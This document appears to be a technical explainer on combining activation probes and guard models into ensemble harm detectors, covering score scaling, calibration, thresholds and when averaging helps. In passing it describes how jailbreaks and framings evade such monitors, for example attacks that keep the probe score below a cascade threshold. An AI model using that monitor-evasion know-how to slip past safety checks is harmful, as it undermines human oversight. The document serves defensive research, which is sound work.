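# Combining activation probes with guard models: score averaging, weighting and tests of complementarity

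## Activation probes, guard models and the scores they give

Developers train large language models to refuse requests for help with, say, nerve agents or ransomware, but users still find phrasings ("jailbreaks") that get harmful answers. Many developers therefore run a detector alongside the model, which scores each exchange for harm and blocks it when the score is high. One common type is the activation probe, a small classifier, often linear, that takes the protected model's internal state as input. Another is the guard model, a separate language model that judges the text. A probe requires almost no extra computation, while a guard model requires a good deal. Since their inputs differ, an obvious approach is to run both and combine the scores, which helps only if each score contains information the other lacks.

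### From activations to a logit

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of a few thousand numbers for each token, and these numbers are called activations. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, has 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The model already computes its activations to write its reply, so obtaining them for a probe takes no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, per token, a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations, while a pass through a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion.

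A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w · x + b

Here x is the vector of activations, w the vector of weights and b the bias. The result z is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function turns it into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logit z is the log-odds of harm, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of harm. A logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 to about 0.88 and a logit of −2 to about 0.12.

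The weights are learned from labelled examples, usually by logistic regression. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses a typical method. It averages the activations over the user's tokens in each of 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts, rescales each dimension to a common spread, and fits the weights with a penalty on large values. It then chooses the layer and the strength of the penalty based on performance on held-out prompts.

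The choice of layer affects a probe's accuracy somewhat. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, fitted a probe to each layer of Qwen3-4B and found that accuracy peaked at layer 22 and was slightly lower at the last layer. A probe can also use several layers by concatenating their vectors into a single x.

The way a probe turns many tokens into one score matters much more. It can use the last token alone, average over all tokens, or take the highest score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested such choices at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them buried in very long prompts full of code. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99% of the buried attacks, because a few harmful tokens barely change an average over so many. One variant that used the maximum caught all of them but also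 flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The probe they chose averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3% of the buried attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts.

### What a guard model returns

Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are guard models that anyone can download. Each takes a piece of text and generates a verdict, in the simplest case the word "safe" or "unsafe". The model assigns a probability to each candidate word, and one can use these probabilities to compute a logit of the same form as the probe's. Other guards are general-purpose models prompted to look for harm. Kramár and colleagues used Gemini models this way and kept only their yes-or-no answers.

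A guard can judge a prompt, a response, or the whole exchange, and the choice changes its results. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) does not treat screening an input and judging a response as interchangeable tasks, and runs every generative guard in both modes. Judging the whole exchange helps when the prompt and response only make sense together. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as food flavorings. The response looks innocent unless one also reads the prompt that set up the code.

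### Thresholds and error rates

To use the scores, someone picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it. The eight scores below are invented and could come from either a probe or a guard model.

| Input | True label | Logit | Probability | Flag at threshold 0 | Flag at threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | harmless | −3.1 | 0.04 | no | no |
| B | harmless | −1.8 | 0.14 | no | no |
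| C | harmless | −0.6 | 0.35 | no | no |
| D | harmless | 0.9 | 0.71 | yes | no |
| E | harmful | −0.2 | 0.45 | no | no |
| F | harmful | 1.2 | 0.77 | yes | no |
| G | harmful | 2.4 | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| H | harmful | 3.7 | 0.98 | yes | yes |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags. It is one in four at a threshold of 0 (input D) and zero at 1.5. A miss is a harmful input that the detector doesn't flag. The detector misses E at a threshold of 0, and both E and F at 1.5. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the detector catches, or one minus the miss rate.

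AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The table contains 16 pairs of one harmful and one harmless input. The harmful input scores higher in 15 of them (the exception is E, which scores below D), so the AUROC is 15/16, or about 0.94. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

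A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that WildGuard had an AUROC of 0.96 on harmful requests with indirect wording but flagged only 54% of them at a false positive rate of 1%. A detector can also block too many harmless requests. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), a probe on a Llama model, using a threshold set on ordinary harmful-versus-harmless data, blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

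Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that get harmful output past the safeguard. It differs from the miss rate because the protected model may refuse a request that the detector let through.

A detector can catch more harmful exchanges by flagging more traffic, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate before comparing recall or attack success rate. They do this by setting each detector's threshold on the same pool of harmless traffic. Karne set every detector to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Cunningham and colleagues used a rate of 0.1%. The rates have to be this low because nearly all traffic is harmless. With a million harmless exchanges a day, a 1% rate would wrongly block 10,000 of them. Kramár and colleagues instead chose thresholds to minimise a weighted sum of errors, in which a false alarm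 on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a miss.

### Why the two might differ

The case for the probe is that it has access to the protected model's own processing. If a request arrives in a cipher that the guard model cannot decode, the protected model must still work out what it means in order to answer it, and that meaning may then be present in its activations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) argues more generally that activation monitors can in many cases be harder to bypass than text filters because they are tied to the model's computation.

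The guard model takes only text as input, but it has its own weights and training data, and it uses a full forward pass to assess harm. A framing that misleads the protected model therefore may not mislead the guard model.

This is all a hypothesis. The two detectors may well share training data, and both may have learned to react to the same explicit words, in which case the second score would add little to the first. And if the activations a probe reads mainly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, a jailbreak that stops the model from refusing also lowers the probe's score.

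### How they compare alone

The strongest recent result for internal readouts comes from Jiao and Anderson, who studied agents, language models that act through software tools. They classified trajectories, which are full records of instructions, tool calls and results. They built matched pairs of trajectories in which the messages and final action were byte-for-byte identical and only the description of the called tool differed, in a way that made one call unsafe. All three guards gave the unsafe trajectory the higher score in at most half of the pairs, which is no better than chance. The same guards ranked more than 70% of pairs correctly when the trajectories differed in openly harmful content.

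A linear direction in the guards' own activations still ranked up to 94% of the tool-use pairs correctly, and in general-purpose models the figure reached 98%. As a check, Jiao and Anderson made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called. Accuracy fell to near chance, as expected if the direction tracks the safety of the action rather than the edit itself.

A probe trained on Qwen3-4B with data from six benchmarks of agent trajectories reached a macro-F1 of 80.7, and a refined version that used several layers reached 86.2. The best guard model, AgentDoG, reached 62.3. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes, and F1 balances recall against false alarms.

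Much of that gap comes from training data. The probe was trained on other trajectories from the same six benchmarks, while the guards were used as released. When each benchmark was held out of training in turn, the refined readout's lead shrank to 4.6 points (65.7 against 61.1), and the plain probe on a Llama model scored 58.3, behind AgentDoG. Qwen3-4B, fully fine-tuned on the probe's training data, beat the plain probe by 3.5 points. The readout also uses activations from a separate frozen model, not from the agent it monitors. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's final verdict can omit information present in its middle layers, but weaker evidence about how well a probe would work on the monitored agent's own activations.

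Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They tested 38 activation readers on 15 open models, using 2,248 requests reworded to be misleading about whether they were harmful. They put harmful requests in slang, a persuasive frame or a jailbreak wrapper, and put harmless ones in the same wrapper or added alarming words. They compared each reader with the protected model's own refusals, setting the reader's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused, typically 4.5%.

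| Detector | Share of harmful prompts caught (median over 15 models) |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last token of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, last token of the request | 32% |
| Latent Guard, last token before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a guard model | 40% |

Latent Guard is a simple activation probe that compares an input's activations with the average activations of harmful and harmless examples. Moving it from the end of the request to the last position before the reply nearly doubled the number of harmful requests it caught. But at that later position the score tracked whether each model refused, and probes built to detect refusal did about as well. Part of the gain was an artefact, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses refusals worded differently. An audit of 135 harmful prompts counted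 as answered found that only 13 had received harmful help.

Mishra and colleagues did not test probes that pool over many tokens, which made a large difference on long prompts at Google DeepMind, and their thresholds depended on about 24 flagged harmless prompts per model. They also measured each reader alone, so a reader that caught no more harmful prompts than the guard could still have caught different ones.

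There is some sign in the Gemini data that a probe and a prompted model can have similar overall error but different weaknesses. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected had a weighted test error of 2.64%, close to the 2.04% of Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash, but it missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, compared with 8.7% for Flash.

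### Three ways to combine them

The simplest way to combine two detectors is to flag an input if either one flags it, but their false alarms add up. Two detectors with false positive rates of 1% each have a combined rate of nearly 2%, unless they wrongly flag the same harmless inputs. In Karne's tests, the best pair under this rule reduced the number of missed dangerous requests from 153 to 108, but the false positive rate rose to 1.8%. At that rate, the best single detector missed 116.

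Averaging works on the scores before any threshold applies. With a weight α for the probe, the ensemble score is

z_ensemble = α · z_probe + (1 − α) · z_guard

and the combined score gets a threshold of its own. Take two detectors that each flag above 1.5 alone, and suppose their average has the same false positive rate with a threshold of 1.1. An input with scores of 1.2 and 1.3 passes both detectors, but its average of 1.25 is over the line. An input with scores of 2.0 and −1.0 goes the other way: the either-one rule flags it, and the average, 0.5, does not. Averaging rewards moderate agreement and discounts a lone alarm, which helps if lone alarms are mostly false and hurts if one detector is catching attacks to which the other is blind.

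A cascade uses the probe's score to choose which inputs to send to the guard model, mainly to save money. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds. Inputs scoring below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as harmful, and the language model classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars were wide. Anthropic's cascade has a single threshold, above which the system calls the guard model and averages its logit with the probe's. In both designs, an attack that keeps the probe's score low enough never reaches the guard model.

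## Putting the two scores on one scale and averaging them

The ensemble score formula requires z_probe and z_guard to be comparable, but the detectors' raw outputs usually aren't. The guard model may return a word instead of a number, its score may run in the opposite direction from the probe's, and its logits may spread over a much wider range. Before averaging, one therefore has to get a continuous score from each detector, make higher scores mean more harmful in both, and put the scores on a common scale. The average then needs a new threshold.

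### A continuous score from the guard model

The probe already gives a logit. For Llama Guard 3, Mishra and colleagues computed one from the probabilities of the two verdict words:

z_guard = ln P(unsafe) − ln P(safe)

A language model computes these probabilities by giving every token in its vocabulary a raw score, exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total. The total is the same for both words and cancels in the difference, so z_guard is the raw score of "unsafe" minus the raw score of "safe". It is also the log-odds of harm if we ignore all other tokens and rescale the two probabilities to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this rescaling for nine guard models.

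This difference is unreliable if the guard puts most of its probability on a third token, such as a line break, because it then compares two very small probabilities. Mishra and colleagues checked for this on 3,742 items. The two verdict words together held at least 0.998 of the probability on every item, and the sign of the score agreed with the generated verdict on 99.6% of them. A different guard or prompt template needs its own check.

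Some guards, such as ShieldGemma, judge one policy at a time, so getting a single score from them takes an extra step. *AERIC* (2026), a study of monitoring harmful dialogue from hidden states, ran ShieldGemma under four policies (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material) and kept the highest probability.

The continuous score can hold information that the verdict loses. When Mishra and colleagues wrapped harmful requests in a persuasive argument, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in their plain version. Yet it ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, with AUROC falling by at most 0.03 for any kind of rewording. The persuasive framing pushed many scores below zero but mostly preserved their order, which an average can still use.

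A judge that returns only a yes or no gives little to average. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) notes that each prompt for a language-model judge gives a single fixed operating point, while a probe's threshold can be set freely. If one codes the judge's yes and no as +3 and −3, averages that with the probe's logit, and flags inputs whose average is above 0.5, this is the same as applying a threshold to the probe's logit of −2 for inputs the judge flagged and 4 for the rest.

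### Direction and span

Sign errors are easy to make. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of a guard adapted to local language use, takes the probability p of the generated verdict and uses p as the score if the verdict is "unsafe" and 1 − p if it is "safe". Without the subtraction, a confident "safe" would look like strong evidence of harm. A small labelled sample is enough to catch this error, since an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score is reversed and needs multiplying by −1. If a reversed score is averaged with a correct one, the two cancel out when the detectors agree.

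Both scores must also refer to the same text. If the probe scores the prompt and the guard scores the response, they may disagree simply because only one of the texts is harmful.

Streaming makes averaging harder because the system scores a reply while the model is still writing it. The probe of Cunningham and colleagues updates at every token, using an exponential moving average (a running score that mixes each new logit into the previous value), while their separate classifier evaluates tokens in batches. Suppose a guard runs every 50 tokens and a reply turns harmful at token 210. At token 240 the probe's score is high, but the guard's latest score is from token 200 and covers only harmless text, so averaging the two pulls the ensemble score down. The system should either pair the guard's score with the probe's score at token 200, or run the guard again on everything up to token 240.

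*AERIC* handles the matching problem by replaying replies fixed in advance. It calls the guards every eight tokens on the prompt plus the reply so far, so all the detectors score the same text and differences between them can't come from different replies.

A streaming system usually blocks at the first flag, as the guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) does, so the outcome of an exchange depends on the highest score it reaches at any point. Averaging the two detectors' scores at each token and then taking the maximum can give a different result from averaging their separate peaks. Suppose the probe's logit reaches 4 at token 50 and falls back to 0, while the guard's stays at 0 until it reaches 4 at token 300. The average of the peaks is 4, but the per-token average never exceeds 2. Averaging the peaks can combine an early false alarm from one detector with an unrelated late one from the other,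 and a live system can't compute that average until the reply is over. Averaging at each token first avoids both problems.

### Equal weights and equal influence

Biometrics researchers have the same scaling problem when they combine several recognition systems. *Cross-Sensor Periocular Biometrics in a Global Pandemic* (2019) combines systems that recognise people from the area around the eye, and notes that each system outputs scores in its own range, so the scores need normalising before fusion.

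Suppose the probe's logits on harmless inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the guard's have a standard deviation of 6. An exchange arrives on which the probe's logit is 2.0 above its harmless mean and the guard's is 3.0 below its own. The plain average of these deviations is

(2.0 − 3.0) / 2 = −0.5

so the exchange looks slightly safer than a typical harmless one. But 2.0 is two standard deviations for the probe, which is unusual, while −3.0 is only half a standard deviation for the guard. Dividing each deviation by its own spread before averaging gives

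(2.0/1 − 3.0/6) / 2 = (2.0 − 0.5) / 2 = +0.75

and the exchange now looks more suspicious than average.

If the two scores are uncorrelated on harmless inputs, their variances (1 and 36) add, and the guard accounts for 36/37, or 97%, of the variance of the plain average. Equal weights on the standardised scores (α = 0.5) correspond to raw weights of 6/7 for the probe and 1/7 for the guard (α = 0.86). A reported weight is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the scores.

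Cunningham and colleagues average the two logits directly and do not mention rescaling them. They trained both detectors on the same distribution of exchanges, which may have left the logits on similar scales. The logits of a probe and a guard downloaded from different places may differ in scale.

To standardise the scores, one runs both detectors on a stored set of harmless exchanges, computes each score's mean and standard deviation, and uses those four numbers for every later input. Using only harmless exchanges makes sense because the spread would otherwise depend on how many attacks were in the set. The standard deviation can be misleading when a guard gives most harmless inputs nearly the same low score and a few very high ones, since those few can account for most of the spread. The interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) is less sensitive to these high scores,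 but it can be close to zero if the low scores are nearly identical.

Standardising the scores gives a poor detector as much influence as a good one, because it does not account for how well either separates harmful from harmless inputs. Measuring that separation requires labels.

### Calibrating first

A detector is calibrated if, among the inputs to which it gives a probability of 0.8, about 80% are harmful. A calibration map converts the raw score into a corrected one, and people mostly use three kinds.

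Temperature scaling divides the logit by a single number T. With T = 3, a logit of 6 (probability 0.998) becomes 2 (probability 0.88). T is fitted on a labelled validation set by choosing the value that makes the true labels most probable. A logit of 0 (probability 0.5) stays at 0 for any T, so temperature scaling doesn't help a guard whose neutral point is in the wrong place. Two such guards are ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, which had their best F1 scores at probability thresholds near 0.1 instead of 0.5 in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of safeguards in Southeast Asian languages.

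Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope and an offset:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B))

Here f is the raw score, and A is negative if higher scores mean more harm. The new logit is −(A·f + B), which rescales and shifts f. *Probability calibration*, a chapter in the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, recommends this method for small samples. It works best when the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same variance.

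Under exactly those conditions one can work out what calibration does to the average. Let s be the standard deviation of the scores within each class, m the midpoint between the two class means, and δ the distance between the means in units of s. The log of how much more likely a score f is among harmful inputs than among harmless ones is

δ · (f − m) / s

The calibrated logit is the standardised score multiplied by δ, the separation between the classes, plus a constant. Calibration therefore standardises the scores and also gives more influence to the detector that separates the classes better. If the separation is 2 for the probe and 3 for the guard, an equal-weight average of calibrated logits gives the guard one and a half times the probe's influence on the standardised scale. The constant doesn't change which inputs the ensemble catches, because it shifts every average by the same amount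 and the new threshold shifts with them. The slopes and weights can also be fitted in one step, as part of choosing α.

Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing step function from raw scores to probabilities. It can correct any distortion that preserves order, but it overfits on small samples and, according to scikit-learn, needs about 1,000 examples to do as well as Platt scaling. All inputs on the same step get the same probability, and these ties can change the AUROC, whereas Platt scaling with a correctly signed slope preserves it. The lowest and highest steps are often at exactly 0 and 1, where the logit is infinite, so averaging logits afterwards requires clipping the probabilities first.

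All three maps must be fitted to both harmful and harmless examples that are not in the detector's training data. A probe with thousands of weights can separate its few thousand training prompts almost perfectly, so a map fitted to those prompts would make the probe look far more reliable than it is on new inputs.

The benefit of calibration for real guards is less clear. Liu and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. They fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a small set of test prompts, and applied it to the other benchmarks. The original Llama Guard's average calibration error on responses fell from 22.7% to 19.4%, while Llama Guard 3's on prompts stayed at 16.1%. The temperature fitted on XSTest did not carry over well to the other benchmarks, though these guards are from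 2023 and 2024 and newer ones may behave differently.

Calibration cannot recover information lost to rounding. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. Converting such a probability back to a logit gives infinity, so all the guard's most confident verdicts become ties. Computing the logit directly, as the difference between the guard's two raw scores at higher precision, avoids this problem. Even then, some guards may have little information to recover. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, moving the threshold hardly changed the results of Gemma-3 27B, a general model prompted to act as a guard, as one would expect if nearly all its scores were close to 0 or 1.

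### Probabilities, logits or ranks

Once both scores are probabilities, they can be averaged directly or as logits, and the results can differ. If the probe gives 0.90 and the guard gives 0.02, the mean probability is 0.46. The logits are ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 and ln(0.02/0.98) = −3.89. Their mean is −0.85, which the sigmoid converts to about 0.30. The two methods can also differ on which of two inputs is more suspicious, as the first two rows show.

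| Probe | Guard | Mean probability | Probability from the mean logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.90 | 0.0002 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

In the last row, the guard has gone from confident to extremely confident that the input is harmless. The mean probability hardly changes, but the mean logit falls sharply. Averaging logits lets a very confident detector nearly override the other, whereas neither detector can move an average of probabilities by more than 0.5.

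The same thing happens at the harmful end, which matters more because the threshold for a false positive rate of 0.1% often lies there. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9999 differ by only about 0.01, but their logits are 4.6 and 9.2. Averaging probabilities instead of logits loses most of that difference.

Averaging logits gives extreme confidence more weight, which is useful only if that confidence is reliable. For Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, Liu and colleagues found that most predictions on a standard set of prompts had a confidence between 90% and 100%, and no guard had an average calibration error below 10%. Plain logit averaging would let such a guard's score outweigh the probe's far too often. Logits are still the better choice for low false positive rates, but only after the guard's scores are rescaled.

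Scores that all range from 0 to 1 can still be on different scales. *Sentra-Guard* (2025), a prompt filter that uses no activation probe, takes a weighted sum of a classifier's confidence, a similarity to stored attacks, and a probability from a model that judges whether one sentence implies another. The similarity is not a probability, so a value of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

Another way to put the scores on one scale is to replace each with the share of a reference set that scores lower, then average the two shares. Rescaling either score, even nonlinearly, makes no difference as long as the order stays the same. In an offline experiment, the test set can serve as the reference. In deployment, exchanges arrive one at a time and need a separate reference set. Ranking them against the day's traffic would make each score depend on what other users were doing, and an attacker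 could lower the rank of harmful requests by flooding the system with them. The reference set therefore has to be a fixed, stored collection of harmless exchanges.

Ranks lose information about the highest scores. Every input that outscores the whole reference set gets a rank of 1, no matter how far above it scores. Averaging ranks can also undervalue a very high score from one detector. An input at the 99.9th percentile for the probe and the 60th for the guard averages 0.80, below the 0.90 of an input at the 90th percentile for both, even though only one harmless input in a thousand would score that high on the probe. Converting the ranks to log-odds before averaging reverses that order (3.7 against 2.2), but makes the result depend heavily on the few highest scores in the reference set.

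### Adding evidence and counting it twice

There is a theoretical reason to prefer logits. The likelihood ratio of a score is how many times more often that score turns up among harmful inputs than among harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, one multiplies the prior odds of harm by the likelihood ratio to get the new odds, and if two scores are independent within each class, one multiplies by both ratios. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition:

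log-odds of harm = prior log-odds + ln LR_probe + ln LR_guard

*Quality-Based Conditional Processing in Multi-Biometrics* (2022) combines recognition systems this way, calibrating each one separately and then summing the log-likelihood ratios.

A detector's logit includes the prior log-odds as well as the log-likelihood ratio. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) notes that logistic calibration yields the ratio only if the two classes are assumed to be equal in size, which makes the prior log-odds zero. If the detectors are calibrated on realistic traffic, where perhaps one exchange in a thousand is harmful, each logit includes prior log-odds of about −6.9, and adding the two logits counts the prior twice. The sum then no longer converts to a correct probability, but the ranking of inputs doesn't change, because the extra −6.9 is the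 same for every input.

Correlated evidence is a more serious problem. If the prior odds are even and each detector gives a probability of 0.9, each has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the detectors are independent, the combined odds are 81 to 1, a probability of 0.988. If the guard duplicates the probe, the correct probability is still 0.9. Averaging the logits gives 0.9 in both cases, which is correct for duplicates but too low for independent detectors.

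It would be a mistake to conclude that averaging solves the problem, because the average is only half the sum and ranks inputs identically. Suppose both detectors respond to explicit wording, which contributes S to each logit, while the probe also has evidence A of its own and the guard has evidence B. If the three pieces are independent, the correct total is S + A + B. The sum of the two logits is 2S + A + B. Now compare a harmless question full of violent words with a harmful request in bland language:

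| Input | S | A | B | Correct total | Average of the two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, alarming words | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmful, bland words | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The average ranks the harmless question above the harmful request. No choice of α fully fixes this, because S gets a weight of α + (1 − α) = 1, while the weights of A and B must add up to 1. The scikit-learn documentation describes the same fault in naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies evidence as if features were independent and so pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1 when features are redundant.

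### A threshold for the average

The average needs its own threshold. If the two standardised scores have a correlation of ρ on harmless inputs, their average has a standard deviation of √((1 + ρ)/2), which is below 1 unless the scores are perfectly correlated. Suppose both scores are normally distributed and each detector flags the 1% of harmless inputs that score above 2.33. With no correlation, the average has a standard deviation of 0.71, so a threshold of 2.33 would flag only about 0.05% of harmless inputs and the ensemble would needlessly miss many attacks. Lowering the threshold to 1.64 restores the 1% rate. Real scores aren't normal, so in practice one sets the threshold by counting how many harmless inputs score above it.

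To set a threshold for the ensemble, one runs both detectors on a pool of harmless exchanges and sorts the exchanges by ensemble score. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* uses the lowest score in the pool that no more than 1% of the pool reaches. With 1,000 exchanges, the threshold is near the tenth-highest score, so a few odd exchanges can move it. For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the pool needs 10,000 exchanges to have about ten at or above the threshold. The pool must not overlap with the training or test data, and the false-positive rate may not hold once traffic changes.

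Tied scores can make the comparison with the single detectors unfair. Suppose rounding gives 60 of 10,000 harmless exchanges a guard probability of exactly 1. A threshold of 1 flags 0.6% of the pool, six times the allowed 0.1%, and no higher score is available. The rule then sets the threshold to infinity, and the guard alone catches nothing. Averaging in almost any other score breaks the ties and brings recall back up, so much of the ensemble's large apparent gain from the probe comes from breaking the ties.

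## When an average beats the better of the two detectors

Averaging adds the weaker detector's information and its noise. Whether the average beats the stronger detector alone depends on how well each separates harmful from harmless inputs and on how much of their noise they share. If both scores are normally distributed, one can calculate exactly when averaging helps.

### Two normal scores

Let z₁ be the better detector's score and z₂ the other's (either one may be the probe). Each score has a standard deviation of 1 among harmless inputs and among harmful ones. The separations δ₁ and δ₂ are the amounts by which the means of z₁ and z₂ are higher on harmful inputs than on harmless ones, with δ₁ ≥ δ₂ > 0. The within-class correlation ρ is the correlation between the two scores among inputs with the same true label, taken to be the same for both labels. It is high if, for instance, the harmless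 questions that get high scores from the probe also tend to get high scores from the guard.

With weights w₁ and w₂, the combined score w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ is higher by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ on harmful inputs, and its variance within each class is w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the separation of the combined score:

D = (w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂) / √(w₁² + w₂² + 2ρw₁w₂)

To get the AUROC, draw one harmful and one harmless input and subtract their combined scores, measured in within-class standard deviations. The difference is normal with mean D and variance 2, so the harmful input scores higher with probability

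AUROC = Φ(D/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A detector with a separation of 2 has an AUROC of Φ(1.41) = 0.921. A larger separation always means a higher AUROC, so the combination beats the better detector exactly when D is greater than δ₁.

### The condition for equal weights and the condition for any weight

With equal weights, the separation is

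D_equal = (δ₁ + δ₂) / √(2 + 2ρ)

Setting this greater than δ₁, dividing by δ₁ and squaring gives the condition under which a plain average of the standardised scores helps:

ρ < (1 + δ₂/δ₁)²/2 − 1

A developer who can choose the weights has an easier condition to meet. Start from z₁ alone and add a small multiple γ of z₂. The gap between the class means grows by γδ₂, while the standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1 + ργ. The separation is then roughly δ₁ + γ(δ₂ − ρδ₁), which is an improvement only if

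ρ < δ₂/δ₁

If giving the weaker score a small weight in the average doesn't help, giving it a larger weight doesn't either. *Circe* (Miao, Li et al., 2026) proves this in an appendix on combining scores that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The proof doesn't depend on what the scores measure, so it also applies to scores that predict harm.

The best weights are in the proportion

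w₁ : w₂ = (δ₁ − ρδ₂) : (δ₂ − ρδ₁)

and they give a separation of

D_best = √((δ₁² + δ₂² − 2ρδ₁δ₂) / (1 − ρ²)) = √(δ₁² + (δ₂ − ρδ₁)² / (1 − ρ²))

Subtracting ρz₁ from z₂ leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with z₁. Its mean is higher by δ₂ − ρδ₁ on harmful inputs, and its variance is 1 − ρ². The squared separations of uncorrelated scores add, so the last term of the second form is the gain in squared separation from adding the weaker detector. This gain is zero if ρ equals δ₂/δ₁.

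These are the weights of Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard way of separating two groups. Su and Liu (1993), in *Linear Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers*, showed that they give the highest detection rate of any weights at every false positive rate when the scores are jointly normal in each class, with the same pattern of variances and correlations in both. If the variances and correlations are also exactly equal, nonlinear rules can't do better either, as *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate for a Fixed False Positive Rate* (2019) notes, because the log-likelihood ratio is then a weighted sum of the two scores.

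The two conditions can be far apart when one detector is much weaker:

| δ₂/δ₁ | Equal weights help if ρ is below | Some positive weight helps if ρ is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | −0.22 | 0.25 |

If ρ falls between the two limits, the weaker score contains useful information, but a plain average weights it so heavily that the ensemble does worse than the better detector alone. A failed equal-weight average therefore doesn't show that the second detector is redundant. Even with uncorrelated scores, equal weighting helps only if the weaker detector has at least 41% of the stronger one's separation.

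The correlation ρ at which combining stops being worthwhile depends on the detectors' relative separations. *Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study, mentions a simulation in which the potential gain faded at correlations of 0.7 and above. In the normal model, averaging two detectors that each have a separation of 2 still raises AUROC from 0.921 to 0.937 at ρ = 0.7. If one detector has half the other's separation, including it at any positive weight doesn't help once ρ reaches 0.5.

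### A worked example

Suppose the better detector has a separation of 2 and the other 1.5, which gives AUROCs of 0.921 and 0.856. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless mean. At that threshold, a detector with separation D catches a share Φ(D − 3.09) of harmful inputs, which is 13.8% for the better detector alone and 5.6% for the other.

| ρ | Best share of weight for the better detector | AUROC, equal weights | AUROC, best weights | Caught at 0.1%, equal weights | Caught at 0.1%, best weights |
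|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.960 | 0.961 | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.938 | 0.941 | 17.9% | 19.0% |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.917 | 0.925 | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.904 | 0.921 | 10.6% | 13.8% |

At ρ = 0.3, the equal average beats the better detector, and choosing the best weights adds little. At ρ = 0.6, the equal average is worse than the better detector because 0.6 is above the limit of 0.53 for equal weights. The best weights still beat it slightly. At ρ = 0.8, no positive weight on the weaker detector helps.

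Small changes in AUROC can correspond to large changes in the number of attacks caught. At ρ = 0.3 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, equal weighting raises the AUROC by less than 0.02 but catches 30% more attacks (17.9% against 13.8%). It still misses more than four in five attacks. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would take a separation of 4.37 in this model, or an AUROC of 0.999.

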